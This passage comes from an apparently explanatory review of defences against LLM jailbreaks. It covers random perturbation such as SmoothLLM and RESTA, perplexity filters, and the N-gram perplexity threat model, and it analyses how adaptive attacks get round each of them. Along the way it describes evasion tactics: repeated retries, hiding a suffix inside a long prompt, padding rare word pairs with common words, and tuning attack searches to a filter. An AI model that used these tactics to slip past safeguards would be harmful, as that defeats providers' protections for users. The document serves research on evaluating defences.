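| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | – | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

At σ = 1.0, RESTA beat SmoothLLM in every column, but it hurt ordinary users because the model followed exact instructions only 27.5% of the time instead of 47.0%. The milder setting preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness but let half of the PAIR attacks through. To test whether the embedding noise mattered, Hase and colleagues replaced it with character noise and kept the token vote. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time, and the AlpacaEval score was 47.5%, both clearly worse than RESTA at σ = 0.8.

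The results for random search are harder to use. RESTA cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 44% on Vicuna and from 69% to zero on Llama 2, but with two other types of noise, which Hase and colleagues picked for those tests. A provider has to choose one setting for all attacks. Character noise with the same token vote also cut the rate on Llama 2 to zero, so RESTA's result there is little evidence of an advantage from using embeddings.

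Hase and colleagues describe the work as an initial proof of concept and report no adaptive attack. RESTA may be easier to attack this way than SmoothLLM, because adding noise to embeddings, unlike changing characters, leaves the number of tokens the same. An attacker with the model's weights could add similar noise while searching for a suffix that still works despite it. RESTA also stops voting after 20 tokens, so if a jailbreak takes effect only later in the answer, the model is by then processing the prompt without noise.

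### Repeated attempts

A defence that draws new random changes for every submission gives the attacker a new chance each time. Suppose that it stops a particular jailbreak with probability p at each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − p^n.

A vote of five copies blocks the attack with probability 0.94 when each copy is harmless with probability 0.8. An attacker who sends the same prompt 12 times then has a better than even chance of getting through at least once, and one who sends it 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%.

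More copies help much more against a fragile attack than a fluent one. With ten copies and the same α of 0.8, the vote fails only 0.64% of the time. Twenty attempts then have a 12% chance of success, and the attacker needs 109 attempts for a 50% chance. But if α is 0.6, which is more realistic for a fluent jailbreak, the ten-copy vote fails about 17% of the time, and 20 attempts have a 97% chance of success.

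This calculation applies to one prompt with a known p. A published success rate is usually an average over many prompts, which causes the same problem here as in the fitted curves for SmoothLLM. If every prompt gets through 6% of the time, trying each one 20 times raises the success rate to 71%. If 6% of the prompts always get through and the rest never do, the rate stays at 6% however many times each is tried.

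Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the weakness of random defences to repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They studied image classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of a picture. One version used new noise each time, while the other used fixed noise so that the same picture always got the same result. As the attacker repeated the attempt, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even when each vote used 100 copies.

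Fixing the noise doesn't protect every input, because an unlucky draw lets a particular attack succeed every time. But on average, repeating an attack is no more likely to succeed than trying it once, whereas with new noise the chance of success keeps rising with repeated attempts.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether unpredictability protects against attackers who have full access to the classifier. They made fixed, non-random versions of three random defences and attacked both versions of each. The first defence takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, and its two versions were about equally robust once each vote used five copies. The two versions of the second defence behaved almost identically. Fixing the noise in the third lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating between just two noise patterns raised it back to 83%. Most of the protection therefore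 came from averaging or cleaning up the input, not from unpredictability.

They conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible, partly because it makes testing harder. If a fixed defence fails on some input, anyone can reproduce the failure, and an evaluator can systematically search nearby inputs for others. With a random defence, the evaluator needs many trials to tell a real weakness from an unlucky draw.

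Attackers can also learn from inconsistent answers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submitted each test input several times and discarded any that got inconsistent verdicts. The measured attack rate rose by 16.7% compared with an attacker who ignored the randomness.

### Limiting the retries

Lucas and colleagues assume that queries are cheap and carry no risk, and a provider can change both. If p is 0.94, limiting an attacker to five attempts instead of 20 reduces their chance of success from 71% to 27%. But an hourly limit only delays the other 15 attempts, and someone with several accounts can make them at once. A provider also can't easily set a low limit on total prompts, because legitimate users send thousands.

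Account bans make each failed attempt risky. If a provider closes an account after three blocked prompts, an attacker has a 17% chance of success with each account and needs about six accounts on average. This could deter a casual user but probably not a determined one, unless new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity. The policy would also ban some ordinary users. With a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 300 harmless prompts can expect three blocks. A provider could instead look for many close variants of one refused prompt, which is better evidence of an attack, although people also rephrase harmless questions that a chatbot has wrongly refused.

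The provider could also compute the random draws for each prompt from its text and a secret key, so that resending the prompt would produce the same altered copies. The provider would have to fix the model's sampling too, because a chatbot that picks its words at random can answer the same copy differently each time. Users could then no longer get a different answer to the same prompt.

If the provider derives the noise from the prompt and a secret key, resending the same prompt produces the same noise, but adding a space or comma produces new noise. Even if the provider ignored spaces and punctuation, the attacker could replace a word with a synonym. Using one noise pattern for all prompts would stop small edits from producing entirely new noise. But an attacker who learned the pattern could search, without querying the provider, for a prompt that survives it. The provider can replace a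 leaked key or pattern, though each replacement gives previously blocked jailbreaks another chance.

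## Text fluency as a limit on the attacker

A perplexity filter avoids the main drawbacks of random perturbation because it makes no copies of the prompt, leaves it unaltered and always gives the same result for the same text. Researchers first proposed it as a defence against adversarial suffixes. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), the final version of their 2024 paper, turned the filter into a constraint that attacks must meet.

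### What perplexity measures

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ).

Perplexity is the geometric mean of the tokens' inverse probabilities. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely ones.

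Perplexity depends on spelling and word order at least as much as on meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045. A perplexity filter can therefore detect strange text, but not harmful requests written in normal-looking sentences.

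Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts they had generated with GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200, disregarding those whose suffix was still the row of exclamation marks from which GCG starts. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Most had much lower perplexities, but some exceeded the attack prompts by a factor of ten. These tended to be single words or short phrases, or to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

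Prompts with adversarial suffixes are fairly long, because the suffix is added to a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set, and their summary scores imply one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and all the suffixes came from GCG's default settings. Alon and Kamfonas did not test an attacker who chose a different length to get past the classifier.

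The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was similar to ordinary text's, so no perplexity threshold could have separated the two. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same division for instructions planted in emails, where a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false alarms.

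### Windows and an adapted attack

A long prompt can hide a short suffix, because perplexity is an average. Suppose that a prompt contains 180 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 30, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

30^0.9 · 10,000^0.1 ≈ 54,

which wouldn't look suspicious. A windowed filter instead splits the prompt into short stretches and blocks it if any one of them is too improbable.

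*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter on five open models with six or seven billion parameters. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed. The plain filter let through 1% of GCG prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models. A filter with ten-token windows let through none on any model. The table shows the share of ordinary instructions that passed.

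| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject about one in ten ordinary prompts. They suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead, or using the filter to help identify malicious users. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token separately, using its context, rather than scoring windows of text. This could let a provider locate the suspicious part of a prompt.

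Jain and colleagues also adapted GCG to the filter by making it minimise a weighted sum,

(1 − a) · L_target + a · L_ppl,

where L_target falls as the model becomes more likely to comply and L_ppl falls with perplexity. With a at 0.1, nearly all the suffixes got past the plain filter but only about 20% got past the windowed one. Larger weights made the attack ineffective. The search had trouble satisfying both aims at once, which surprised Jain and colleagues because attacks on image classifiers usually overcome such obstacles quickly. An image can change by tiny amounts in many directions, while a text attack has to replace whole tokens.

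Suffixes shorter than 20 tokens did better. With ten tokens, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests before filtering, and 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. If passing and succeeding were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both, compared with 5% for 20 tokens and 9% for five. Plain requests with no suffix always passed the filter, and they succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco. So even the best of these adapted attacks gained the attacker little or nothing.

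Paraphrasing was less encouraging. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompt once cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for plain requests. But when Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and assumed that the attacker had its weights, existing search methods could get an adversarial string through the rewriting. The perplexity filter's strength therefore depended on a specific weakness in the search methods of 2023. Jain and colleagues say this weakness might or might not disappear quickly.

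### Computing power as a limit

Jain and colleagues used these results to argue for a threat model that limits the attacker's computing power, counted in evaluations of the model. They see little value in limiting how much an attacker changes a prompt, and the model's maximum input length is too large to constrain the attacker. In their own tests, they allowed the attacker 513,000 evaluations spread over two models, the same number Zou and colleagues used for GCG. They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where a single gradient computation can be enough.

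Under this view, a defence is useful if it makes successful attacks take much more effort, even if a patient enough attacker can still break it. The budget also indirectly limits suffix length. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, but the attacker can still test only a fixed number, so a longer suffix isn't necessarily better. This fits the result that 10-token suffixes worked better than 20-token ones.

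However, an attack that takes a lot of compute by the standards of image research can still cost little money. Alon and Kamfonas used one A100 graphics processor for 50 hours to generate suffixes for 67 requests, or about 45 minutes per request. They didn't check which suffixes worked, so each successful one may take more compute. An attacker can also reuse a suffix for other requests or share it online, so the compute needed to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to the compute needed for each use.

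Jain and colleagues also want researchers to pay more attention to grey-box attackers, who can't see key parts of the defence or the model's weights. They treat robustness to white-box attackers as an aspiration. An attacker who has the weights of an open model can train it to stop refusing, and so doesn't need a jailbreak. For closed models, secrecy can provide real protection, and they point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID largely rely on it. This is a fair description of commercial practice, but relying on secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, and outsiders can't easily check how safe a secret defence is.

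### From filter to constraint

Many attack methods already try to produce fluent text, and perplexity filters are an established defence. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that low perplexity has become a constraint on attacks in practice, and propose stating it explicitly and measuring it the same way for every model. Whether the constraint is itself a defence is a separate question.

If perplexity were measured with the target model, success rates under a perplexity limit wouldn't be comparable across models. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter rejected 2.5% of ordinary prompts with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco, although the prompts and the rule for setting the threshold were the same. It would also be hard to explain why a particular text had scored high, because the score comes from billions of parameters.

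Boreiko and colleagues therefore use an N-gram model, which predicts a token from the N − 1 tokens before it by counting how often they occur together in a large body of text. Their threat model uses bigrams, meaning pairs of neighbouring tokens, with counts from one trillion tokens. Let C(u) be the number of times token u occurs in that text, C(u, v) the number of times v comes directly after u, and V the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The estimated probability of v after u is

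P(v | u) = (C(u, v) + 1) / (C(u) + V).

Adding 1 to every pair count is called smoothing. Without it, a pair that never occurs in the training text would have a probability of zero and any prompt containing it would have infinite perplexity. Adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. For a stretch of text with m pairs, the perplexity is then

PPL = [ Π 1/P(x_i | x_{i−1}) ]^(1/m).

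In this example, the phrase is "feed the hungry cat", each word is one token, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does. The counts in the table are invented.

| Pair | Count of first token | Count of pair | 1/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| feed, the | 20 million | 2 million | 10 |
| the, hungry | 40 billion | 1 million | 40,000 |
| hungry, cat | 4 million | 5,000 | 806 |

The perplexity is the cube root of 10 × 40,000 × 806, or about 686. Replacing "cat" with a token that never follows "hungry" in the training text lowers the last probability to 1/4,032,000 and raises the perplexity to about 11,700.

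The filter computes this for windows of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold because it passes 99.9% of ordinary text. Even the altered phrase would pass, although it contains a pair that never occurs in a trillion tokens. The threshold is higher than 32,000, the perplexity any text would have if all 32,000 tokens were always equally likely.

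The threshold has to be this high because ordinary prompts contain unusual names, abbreviations and typos, and a single strange window is enough to reject a prompt. It still excludes typical gibberish. If a common token is followed by one that never comes after it, 1/P is roughly the number of times the common token occurs, which may be in the millions or billions. A few such pairs in a window of eight are enough to exceed the threshold, unless the other pairs are very common. An attacker's text therefore only has to avoid too many very improbable pairs close together, and doesn't have to be fluent in the everyday sense.

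The bigram model measures only how well each word fits the one before it, so a string can have a low score even if the whole makes no sense. A large language model would detect this, so the bigram limit is a weaker test of fluency. But anyone can compute the same score from the same table of counts, look up the word pairs responsible for it, and check it without running the target model.

### Five attacks on ten models

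Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks against ten models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks. They used GCG, PRS and PAIR, along with BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens that a language model considers likely, and AutoDAN, which repeatedly mutates and recombines handwritten prompts.

PRS was the strongest attack when there was no limit on perplexity, with an average success rate of 0.89. The filter reduced this to 0.00, but the average rose to 0.82 when Boreiko and colleagues adapted the search to the limit. An attacker who knew about the filter therefore lost only about 8% of the attack's original success. On Llama 2 7B, however, the adapted attack regained only about three fifths of its original success.

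The average for GCG without adaptation is misprinted as 0.09 in the table of filtered success rates. That is the sum of the ten rows, so the average is about 0.01. The lower figure also fits the 97% average reduction that Boreiko and colleagues report, whereas an average of 0.09 would mean a reduction of at most 91%, even if every attack succeeded without the filter. A reader who relied on the printed figure would think that a significant minority of ordinary GCG suffixes get through, when hardly any do.

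PRS's recovery from 0.00 to 0.82 appears to contradict the finding by Jain and colleagues that adaptive attacks on perplexity filters are hard. Several differences may explain this. Jain and colleagues set a much stricter threshold, which rejected almost 9% of ordinary prompts with the windowed filter instead of 0.1%. Their filter also used a full language model, which considers all the preceding text instead of just one token. Their attack traded perplexity against success in a weighted sum, while the adapted PRS treats the limit as a pass-or-fail condition, so below the threshold it can focus only on making the model comply. The two studies suggest that the protection depends heavily on how many false alarms a provider accepts and how well the attack is adapted.

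Boreiko and colleagues adapted all the attacks to a perplexity limit and found that success rates against safety-tuned models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search token by token still did significantly better than recent ones in which a language model writes the prompt. The limit barely reduces the success rates of fluent attacks such as PAIR, but these didn't catch up because the search methods could satisfy the limit too and had been much more successful to begin with.

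Without adaptation, PRS would rank last with a success rate of zero, and a reader might conclude that rewording was the main threat. Comparing attacks under a constraint is therefore informative only if researchers adapt each attack to it with similar care. This is difficult to guarantee, since PRS and GCG needed changes and PAIR mostly met the limit already.

Because every score is made up of counts, Boreiko and colleagues could also examine which pairs the successful attacks used, and they found that these attacks relied heavily on rare ones. Some of these pairs never occurred in the training text, while others were rare overall but typical of a particular source, such as Reddit posts or computer code. One plausible explanation is that safety training contains few examples of such text, so the model is less likely to refuse prompts that contain it. The counts alone don't establish this,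 since the search may use rare pairs simply because there are far more of them to choose from.

### Perplexity under the target model

Boreiko and colleagues compared their limit with one based on the target model's own perplexity, the measure Jain and colleagues used. An adapted attack reached a success rate of 0.62 under both limits, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the one based on the target model's perplexity.

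They argue that limiting a suffix's perplexity under the target model gives a false sense of robustness. Checking a suffix against this limit requires running a large neural network, whereas looking up bigram counts takes almost no computation. If an experimenter gives attacks under each limit the same computing power, the one using the target model's perplexity can try far fewer suffixes and will probably succeed less often. The model would then seem harder to jailbreak because checking the limit uses up computation, not because it resists attacks better, and an attacker who keeps going may do just as well as before.

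The comparison used only 50 requests, so a rate of 0.62 means 31 successes and has a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. Boreiko and colleagues also capped the number of steps for the attack on the target model's perplexity, and a longer search might have succeeded more often. The two underlying rates may therefore differ somewhat. Even so, the result shows an attacker can meet a perplexity limit based on a full language model, which Jain and colleagues had found very difficult two years earlier.

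An attacker would need this extra computation if the provider used such a filter. By the reasoning of Jain and colleagues, that would count in the filter's favour. But a factor of 4.5 is small. It would turn 45 minutes of computation into about three and a half hours, which is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to search for a suffix.

The two versions of the paper by Boreiko and colleagues also treat computation differently. The 2024 version limits the number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, that an attack can perform. The 2025 version reports FLOPs alongside the success rates but doesn't limit them. FLOPs are a better unit than model evaluations for comparing attacks, because evaluating a large model takes much more computation than evaluating a small one and some attacks also run a second model.

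Dropping the compute budget avoids having to choose a fixed number of FLOPs, which is somewhat arbitrary and becomes less realistic as computing gets cheaper. The perplexity threshold is at least based on something a provider cares about, which is how many ordinary prompts the filter rejects. But without a budget, it can be harder to say which of two attacks is better. One may succeed slightly more often but need a hundred times as much computation, and the threat model no longer specifies how to weigh success rate against computation.

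### Stricter limits and other languages

Boreiko and colleagues also examined a lower threshold, which passes 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%. It leaves the attacker with fewer acceptable prompts and in principle cannot help any attack, because every prompt that meets it also meets the looser threshold. But a provider that used it as a filter would reject 1 ordinary prompt in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, and Jain and colleagues called a rate not far from 1 in 20 untenable.

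The rejection rate also depends greatly on the language. At the standard threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of English text but 68.7% of Finnish text. Even the English figure is three times the 0.1% that Boreiko and colleagues aimed for, which shows that the pass rate depends on the text used to set the threshold. The Finnish figure is presumably so high because the trillion tokens included little Finnish. When a language is rare in the model's data, most of its normal word pairs look as improbable as gibberish.

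A provider could add more Finnish text to the counts or set a separate threshold for each language. Separate thresholds would need a reliable way to identify the language, and an attacker could try to disguise a suffix as whichever language had the loosest limit. Adding text would avoid these problems but change the perplexity of every prompt, so results from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

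This limits how well the threshold represents attacks on a real chatbot. The constraint would exclude most jailbreaks written in Finnish, even if they looked natural to a Finnish speaker. A provider with Finnish customers would still have to let them through, because a filter with that threshold would reject about two thirds of those customers' ordinary prompts.

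## Should specific defences be part of the threat model?

The perplexity limit turns a filter into a rule about which attacks count. Researchers could do the same with other defences, for example by counting only jailbreaks that also get past Llama Guard or survive SmoothLLM. Boreiko and colleagues don't discuss either option. They cite the SmoothLLM paper only for its judge, and they note that attackers can fool learned filters too. But several of their points support leaving such defences out. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

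1. A threat model exists so that researchers can compare attacks with each other and models with each other.
2. A comparison needs conditions that are the same for every model.
3. Filters and perturbation schemes differ between providers and change from version to version.
4. Attackers can fool a learned filter, so including one adds a second target.
5. An expensive defence makes tests costly, which can hide a weakness.

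The conclusion is that a threat model should contain only limits that hold for any model.

Testing a model together with its defences can hide which model is more robust. Suppose jailbreaks succeed on 40% of requests to model A, but its provider's filter blocks three quarters of the successful prompts, which leaves 10%. Suppose they succeed on 20% of requests to model B, and a weaker filter blocks one fifth of those, which leaves 16%. A's users get the safer product, although model B resists jailbreaks better without a filter. Someone who saw only the combined figures would wrongly conclude that model A is more resistant, and each figure would be out of date as soon as the provider replaced its filter.

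### Uses other than comparison

According to the plain-language summary of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, jailbreaks are hard to compare, which slows the development of defences. Comparing them is therefore a step towards better defences, and researchers will eventually have to test those defences too.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) uses a threat model to organise the red-teaming of real applications, where the aim is to find the weaknesses of a particular system rather than to make comparisons. If that system has a filter, the threat model should include it. Otherwise, the red team would waste time on prompts that the filter already blocks and would never look for ways past it.

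A threat model can also set the limits of a claim about one defence, without comparing it with anything. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined safeguards for models whose weights are public and found them so hard to test that an evaluation can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They recommend restricting claims about safeguards to well-defined and carefully examined threat models, so that stakeholders get a candid assessment.

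The premise about comparison is too broad, but the argument can still support a narrower conclusion. It applies to filters that researchers use as constraints, which rule out attacks even on models that nobody runs with those filters, but it gives no reason to leave a filter out of the description of a product that has one.

### One system prompt and one tokenizer

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko and colleagues describe their perplexity limit as "neutral". The rest of their threat model is less neutral, since they use Llama 2's system prompt for every model.

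Llama 2's system prompt is a specific defence when it contains safety instructions. Meta wrote this prompt, while other providers write their own and can change them at any time. If variation between providers were enough to exclude a defence from the threat model, it would exclude this prompt too.

One argument for including a system prompt is that a chatbot test has to set it somehow, and leaving it empty is probably less realistic. A fixed prompt also gives every model the same instructions, which anyone can read. But a model may follow a safety prompt more closely if its developers trained or tested it with that prompt, which would favour Llama 2 over the other models.

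The results are compatible with such an advantage but don't establish it. The adapted PRS attack regained nearly all of its original success on average, but only about three fifths on Llama 2 7B. Either the system prompt or the model's safety training might explain this. To separate the two, researchers could run every model with several system prompts, including the one its developer recommends. If the ranking of the models changed with the prompt, the original result would apply only to the specific combinations of model and prompt that were tested.

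A text's bigram score depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Boreiko and colleagues always use Llama 2's tokenizer for their model-agnostic perplexity limit, so a text gets the same score whichever model receives it.

The perplexity limit is the same for all models, but it may be harder to meet when attacking some of them. Attacks such as GCG and PRS search for a suffix by replacing the target's tokens, while the limit counts pairs of adjacent Llama 2 tokens. If the target shares Llama 2's tokenizer, replacing one token in the middle of a suffix usually changes two of these pairs. If the target has a different tokenizer, one of its tokens may become three of Llama 2's, and replacing it then changes four pairs. This may make it harder to stay under the limit, though it may not, because pieces of the same word often occur together and so add little to the perplexity.

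### One threshold for every language

The standard threshold rejects more than two thirds of ordinary Finnish text. That would be unacceptable in a filter for Finnish customers, but researchers who only want to compare models aren't serving customers. If their test requests are in English, the researchers can argue that the threshold affects every model in the same way.

However, the comparison then omits attacks that real models face. Safety training covers some languages poorly, and attackers already exploit this. Suppose two models are equally good at refusing harmful requests in English, but only one has learned to refuse them in Finnish. The threat model excludes most Finnish prompts, so applying it equally to both models would still hide this difference and give them almost the same score.

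Until the counts include much more text in other languages, the results of Boreiko and colleagues are most safely read as a comparison of how models handle attacks in English. This is reasonable to measure, although the term "neutral" suggests something broader.

### What a frozen filter would measure

Filters differ between providers, but researchers can hold one constant, as Boreiko and colleagues did with a system prompt. Meta has published Llama Guard's weights, so a threat model could require every jailbreak to get past a specific version at a specific threshold. This condition would never change and would be the same for every model. It would also be model-agnostic by the usual definition, because Llama Guard's score doesn't depend on the model under test.

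The better objection is that requiring jailbreaks to pass an instruction filter would make their success rate a poor guide to how well the model itself resists them. A jailbreak has to keep the harmful intent of the original request, and an instruction filter is meant to block harmful intent, so every jailbreak that got past the filter would be one of the filter's mistakes. The success rate would measure how often an attacker can find a prompt that the filter misjudges and the model also answers. A provider that runs both needs to know this rate.

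A perplexity limit doesn't have this problem. A fluent rewording of a harmful request can pass the limit because its perplexity is low. The limit has still worked as designed, since perplexity doesn't measure harm.

The problem is clearest with a perfect filter. Let A be the set of prompts that the filter admits. For each harmful request x, the test looks for the

max J(M(x′), x) over all x′ in A that keep the intent of x.

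A perfect instruction filter would block every prompt with harmful intent, so the attacker would have no x′ to try. The attack success rate would then be zero for every model, even one with no safety training. Improving the filter would therefore make the threat model less informative about the models.

Real filters are far from perfect, but a good one could still make models hard to tell apart. Suppose that attacks succeed on 60% of requests to one model and 30% of requests to another, and that a filter lets through 1 in 20 of the prompts that would otherwise succeed against each. The success rates fall to 3% and 1.5%, or about nine successes for one model and four or five for the other if each receives 300 requests. That gap is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap without the filter would be nearly eight times its standard error. With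 the filter, researchers would need about 800 requests per model for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, and common test collections have only 100 to 500.

Models are much easier to compare under the perplexity limit, because the best adapted attack still succeeds on most requests. This depends on the threshold, since a limit strict enough to stop nearly every attack would make models just as hard to distinguish.

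### Results that carry over to any filter

Leaving input filters out has another advantage, which depends on the fact that a filter can block a prompt but not change it. Any prompt that succeeds against a model behind a filter must also succeed against the model alone:

{x′ : s(x′) < τ and J(M(x′), x) = 1} ⊆ {x′ : J(M(x′), x) = 1}.

The best possible attack on the model alone is therefore at least as successful as the best possible attack on the same model behind any input filter. A provider can use the result for the model alone as a cautious estimate of attack success with any filter, including one it adopts later. A result obtained with one provider's filter may underestimate attack success against other providers' systems.

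The relation holds for the best possible attacks, but researchers measure the attacks they have, so a stronger attack developed later may succeed more often against the filtered system than the earlier attack did against the bare model. The estimate can also be far too high for a provider with a good filter.

Testing a model alone can't provide an upper limit on the attack success rate for a system that alters its prompts. Random perturbation defences such as SmoothLLM do this, so a prompt that the model refuses in its original form may succeed after some characters change. The success rate on Phi-4 did rise with SmoothLLM, although that may have been chance.

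The perplexity limit also means that the published success rate may be too low for providers without a perplexity filter, because attackers can send them gibberish that the threat model excludes. For PRS, the difference between the rates with and without the limit was small on average but much larger on Llama 2 7B. Reporting both rates would serve providers with and without such a filter.

### A second target

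An attack on a filtered model can fail for several reasons. The model may have refused every prompt the filter admitted, or the filter may have blocked every prompt that would have worked. It is also possible that some prompts would pass the filter and jailbreak the model, but the search was too weak to find them. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't show whether the model or the filter stopped the attack.

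Filters also offer much less protection once attackers take them into account. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to fully or substantially break all 12 published defences they tested. They regard filters as "useful—but limited", because filters are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Adding more filters didn't solve the underlying problem in their tests.

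Attackers' ability to fool a filter isn't by itself a reason to leave it out of the threat model. They can also fool the model under test, and the adapted PRS attack shows that they can meet a perplexity limit. More importantly, a provider will want to retrain a filter that lets through a harmful request. Researchers who had put that filter in their threat model would then have to choose between keeping a version with known weaknesses and adopting the new one, which would make their earlier results incomparable with later ones. The bigram limit avoids this problem because it is meant to allow text made of reasonably common word pairs, so it doesn't need repair when an attack meets it.

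Trained filters are also more vulnerable to a single string that works on many prompts. The perplexity limit depends on the worst eight-token window in a prompt. Adding text at the end leaves all the earlier windows as they were, so for a prompt x and any suffix α,

highest window(x + α) ≥ highest window(x),

apart from a possible change in how the tokenizer splits the text at the join. If a prompt is over the limit, no suffix can bring it back under. A trained filter has no such property. The classifier that Kumar and colleagues attacked caught every plain request in their test and none with 12 added tokens. If someone found one string that did this for most requests, anyone could add it, and a threat model based on that classifier would hardly restrict attackers at all.

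An attacker can evade the bigram limit by placing common words between rare pairs, so that no window contains too many. But this changes the text that made the jailbreak work, so the attacker has to check that the jailbreak still works.

Nasr and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to compare defences that researchers test one by one. Because the 12 defences had no unified evaluation procedure, the team used the procedure from each original paper and added some benchmarks. They warn that the resulting rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences. Their study can therefore support the claim that published defences are weaker than they looked, but it can't be used to rank them.

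### How cost can hide weakness

A defence that does nothing can look effective if it uses enough computation. Suppose that a provider has its model answer every prompt ten times, returns the first answer and discards the other nine. Suppose also that each prompt an attack tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others, and that an experimenter has enough computing power to try 2,000 prompts on the undefended model. The chance that at least one of them works is

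1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

With the sham defence in place, the same computing power is enough for only 200 prompts, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

The experimenter would measure a drop in the success rate from 86% to 18%, although the defence never stopped an attack. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues call apparent robustness "obfuscated security" when it comes from the amount of compute the attack needs. Their main example is a perplexity limit computed with the target model.

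SmoothLLM and erase-and-check do more than the sham defence, but if an experimenter attacked them with a fixed amount of computing power, some of the measured reduction in successful attacks would still come from having fewer tries rather than from the protection. The experimenter could separate the two effects by giving attacks the same number of tries with and without the defence, or by using the sham defence as a control so that both tests use the same computing power per prompt.

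Adaptive attacks can avoid some of the computation that a defence adds. If a sham defence generated nine unused answers for each prompt, an attacker who knew this would skip them and search as quickly as before. Against SmoothLLM, an attacker could test most candidate prompts on two or three altered copies and use all ten only for the most promising. Running a defence can therefore take much more computation than attacking it.

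Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers ample computing power, accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can provide, as with encryption. But they don't think that requiring an attacker to run a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours counts as real security. Jain and colleagues see more value in increasing the computation an attack requires.

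With these precautions, the amount of computation a defence requires is mainly a problem of experimental design. It is a good reason to be suspicious of a low success rate against a computationally heavy defence, but not a reason in principle to leave that defence out of a threat model. It still matters in practice because few researchers can run unlimited tests. The problem also concerns attackers who do the computation themselves, whereas the provider processes the extra copies when someone attacks a public chatbot by sending it prompts.

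### Attacks that cost almost nothing

Boreiko and colleagues report the computation that each attack used but, as they discuss, this measure misses ready-made attacks. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum needs almost no computing power, even if its author spent days writing it. It also leaves out the human work behind the handwritten prompts that AutoDAN starts from.

The gap can be large even for attacks found by computer. If it takes an amount of computation C to find a jailbreak and people use it m times, the average cost per use is

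C/m + the cost of sending the prompt.

A 45-minute search on one graphics processor averages less than 3 seconds of computing time per request if the jailbreak it finds works for 1,000 requests.

Counting computation can still make sense for comparing search methods. Researchers can give every method the same starting templates and report separately how well the templates work without any search. Old jailbreaks also stop working when developers train models to refuse them, and attackers then have to run a new search. The count is useful as an estimate of the computation that search would take, but it doesn't measure the computation needed to use an attack that already works.

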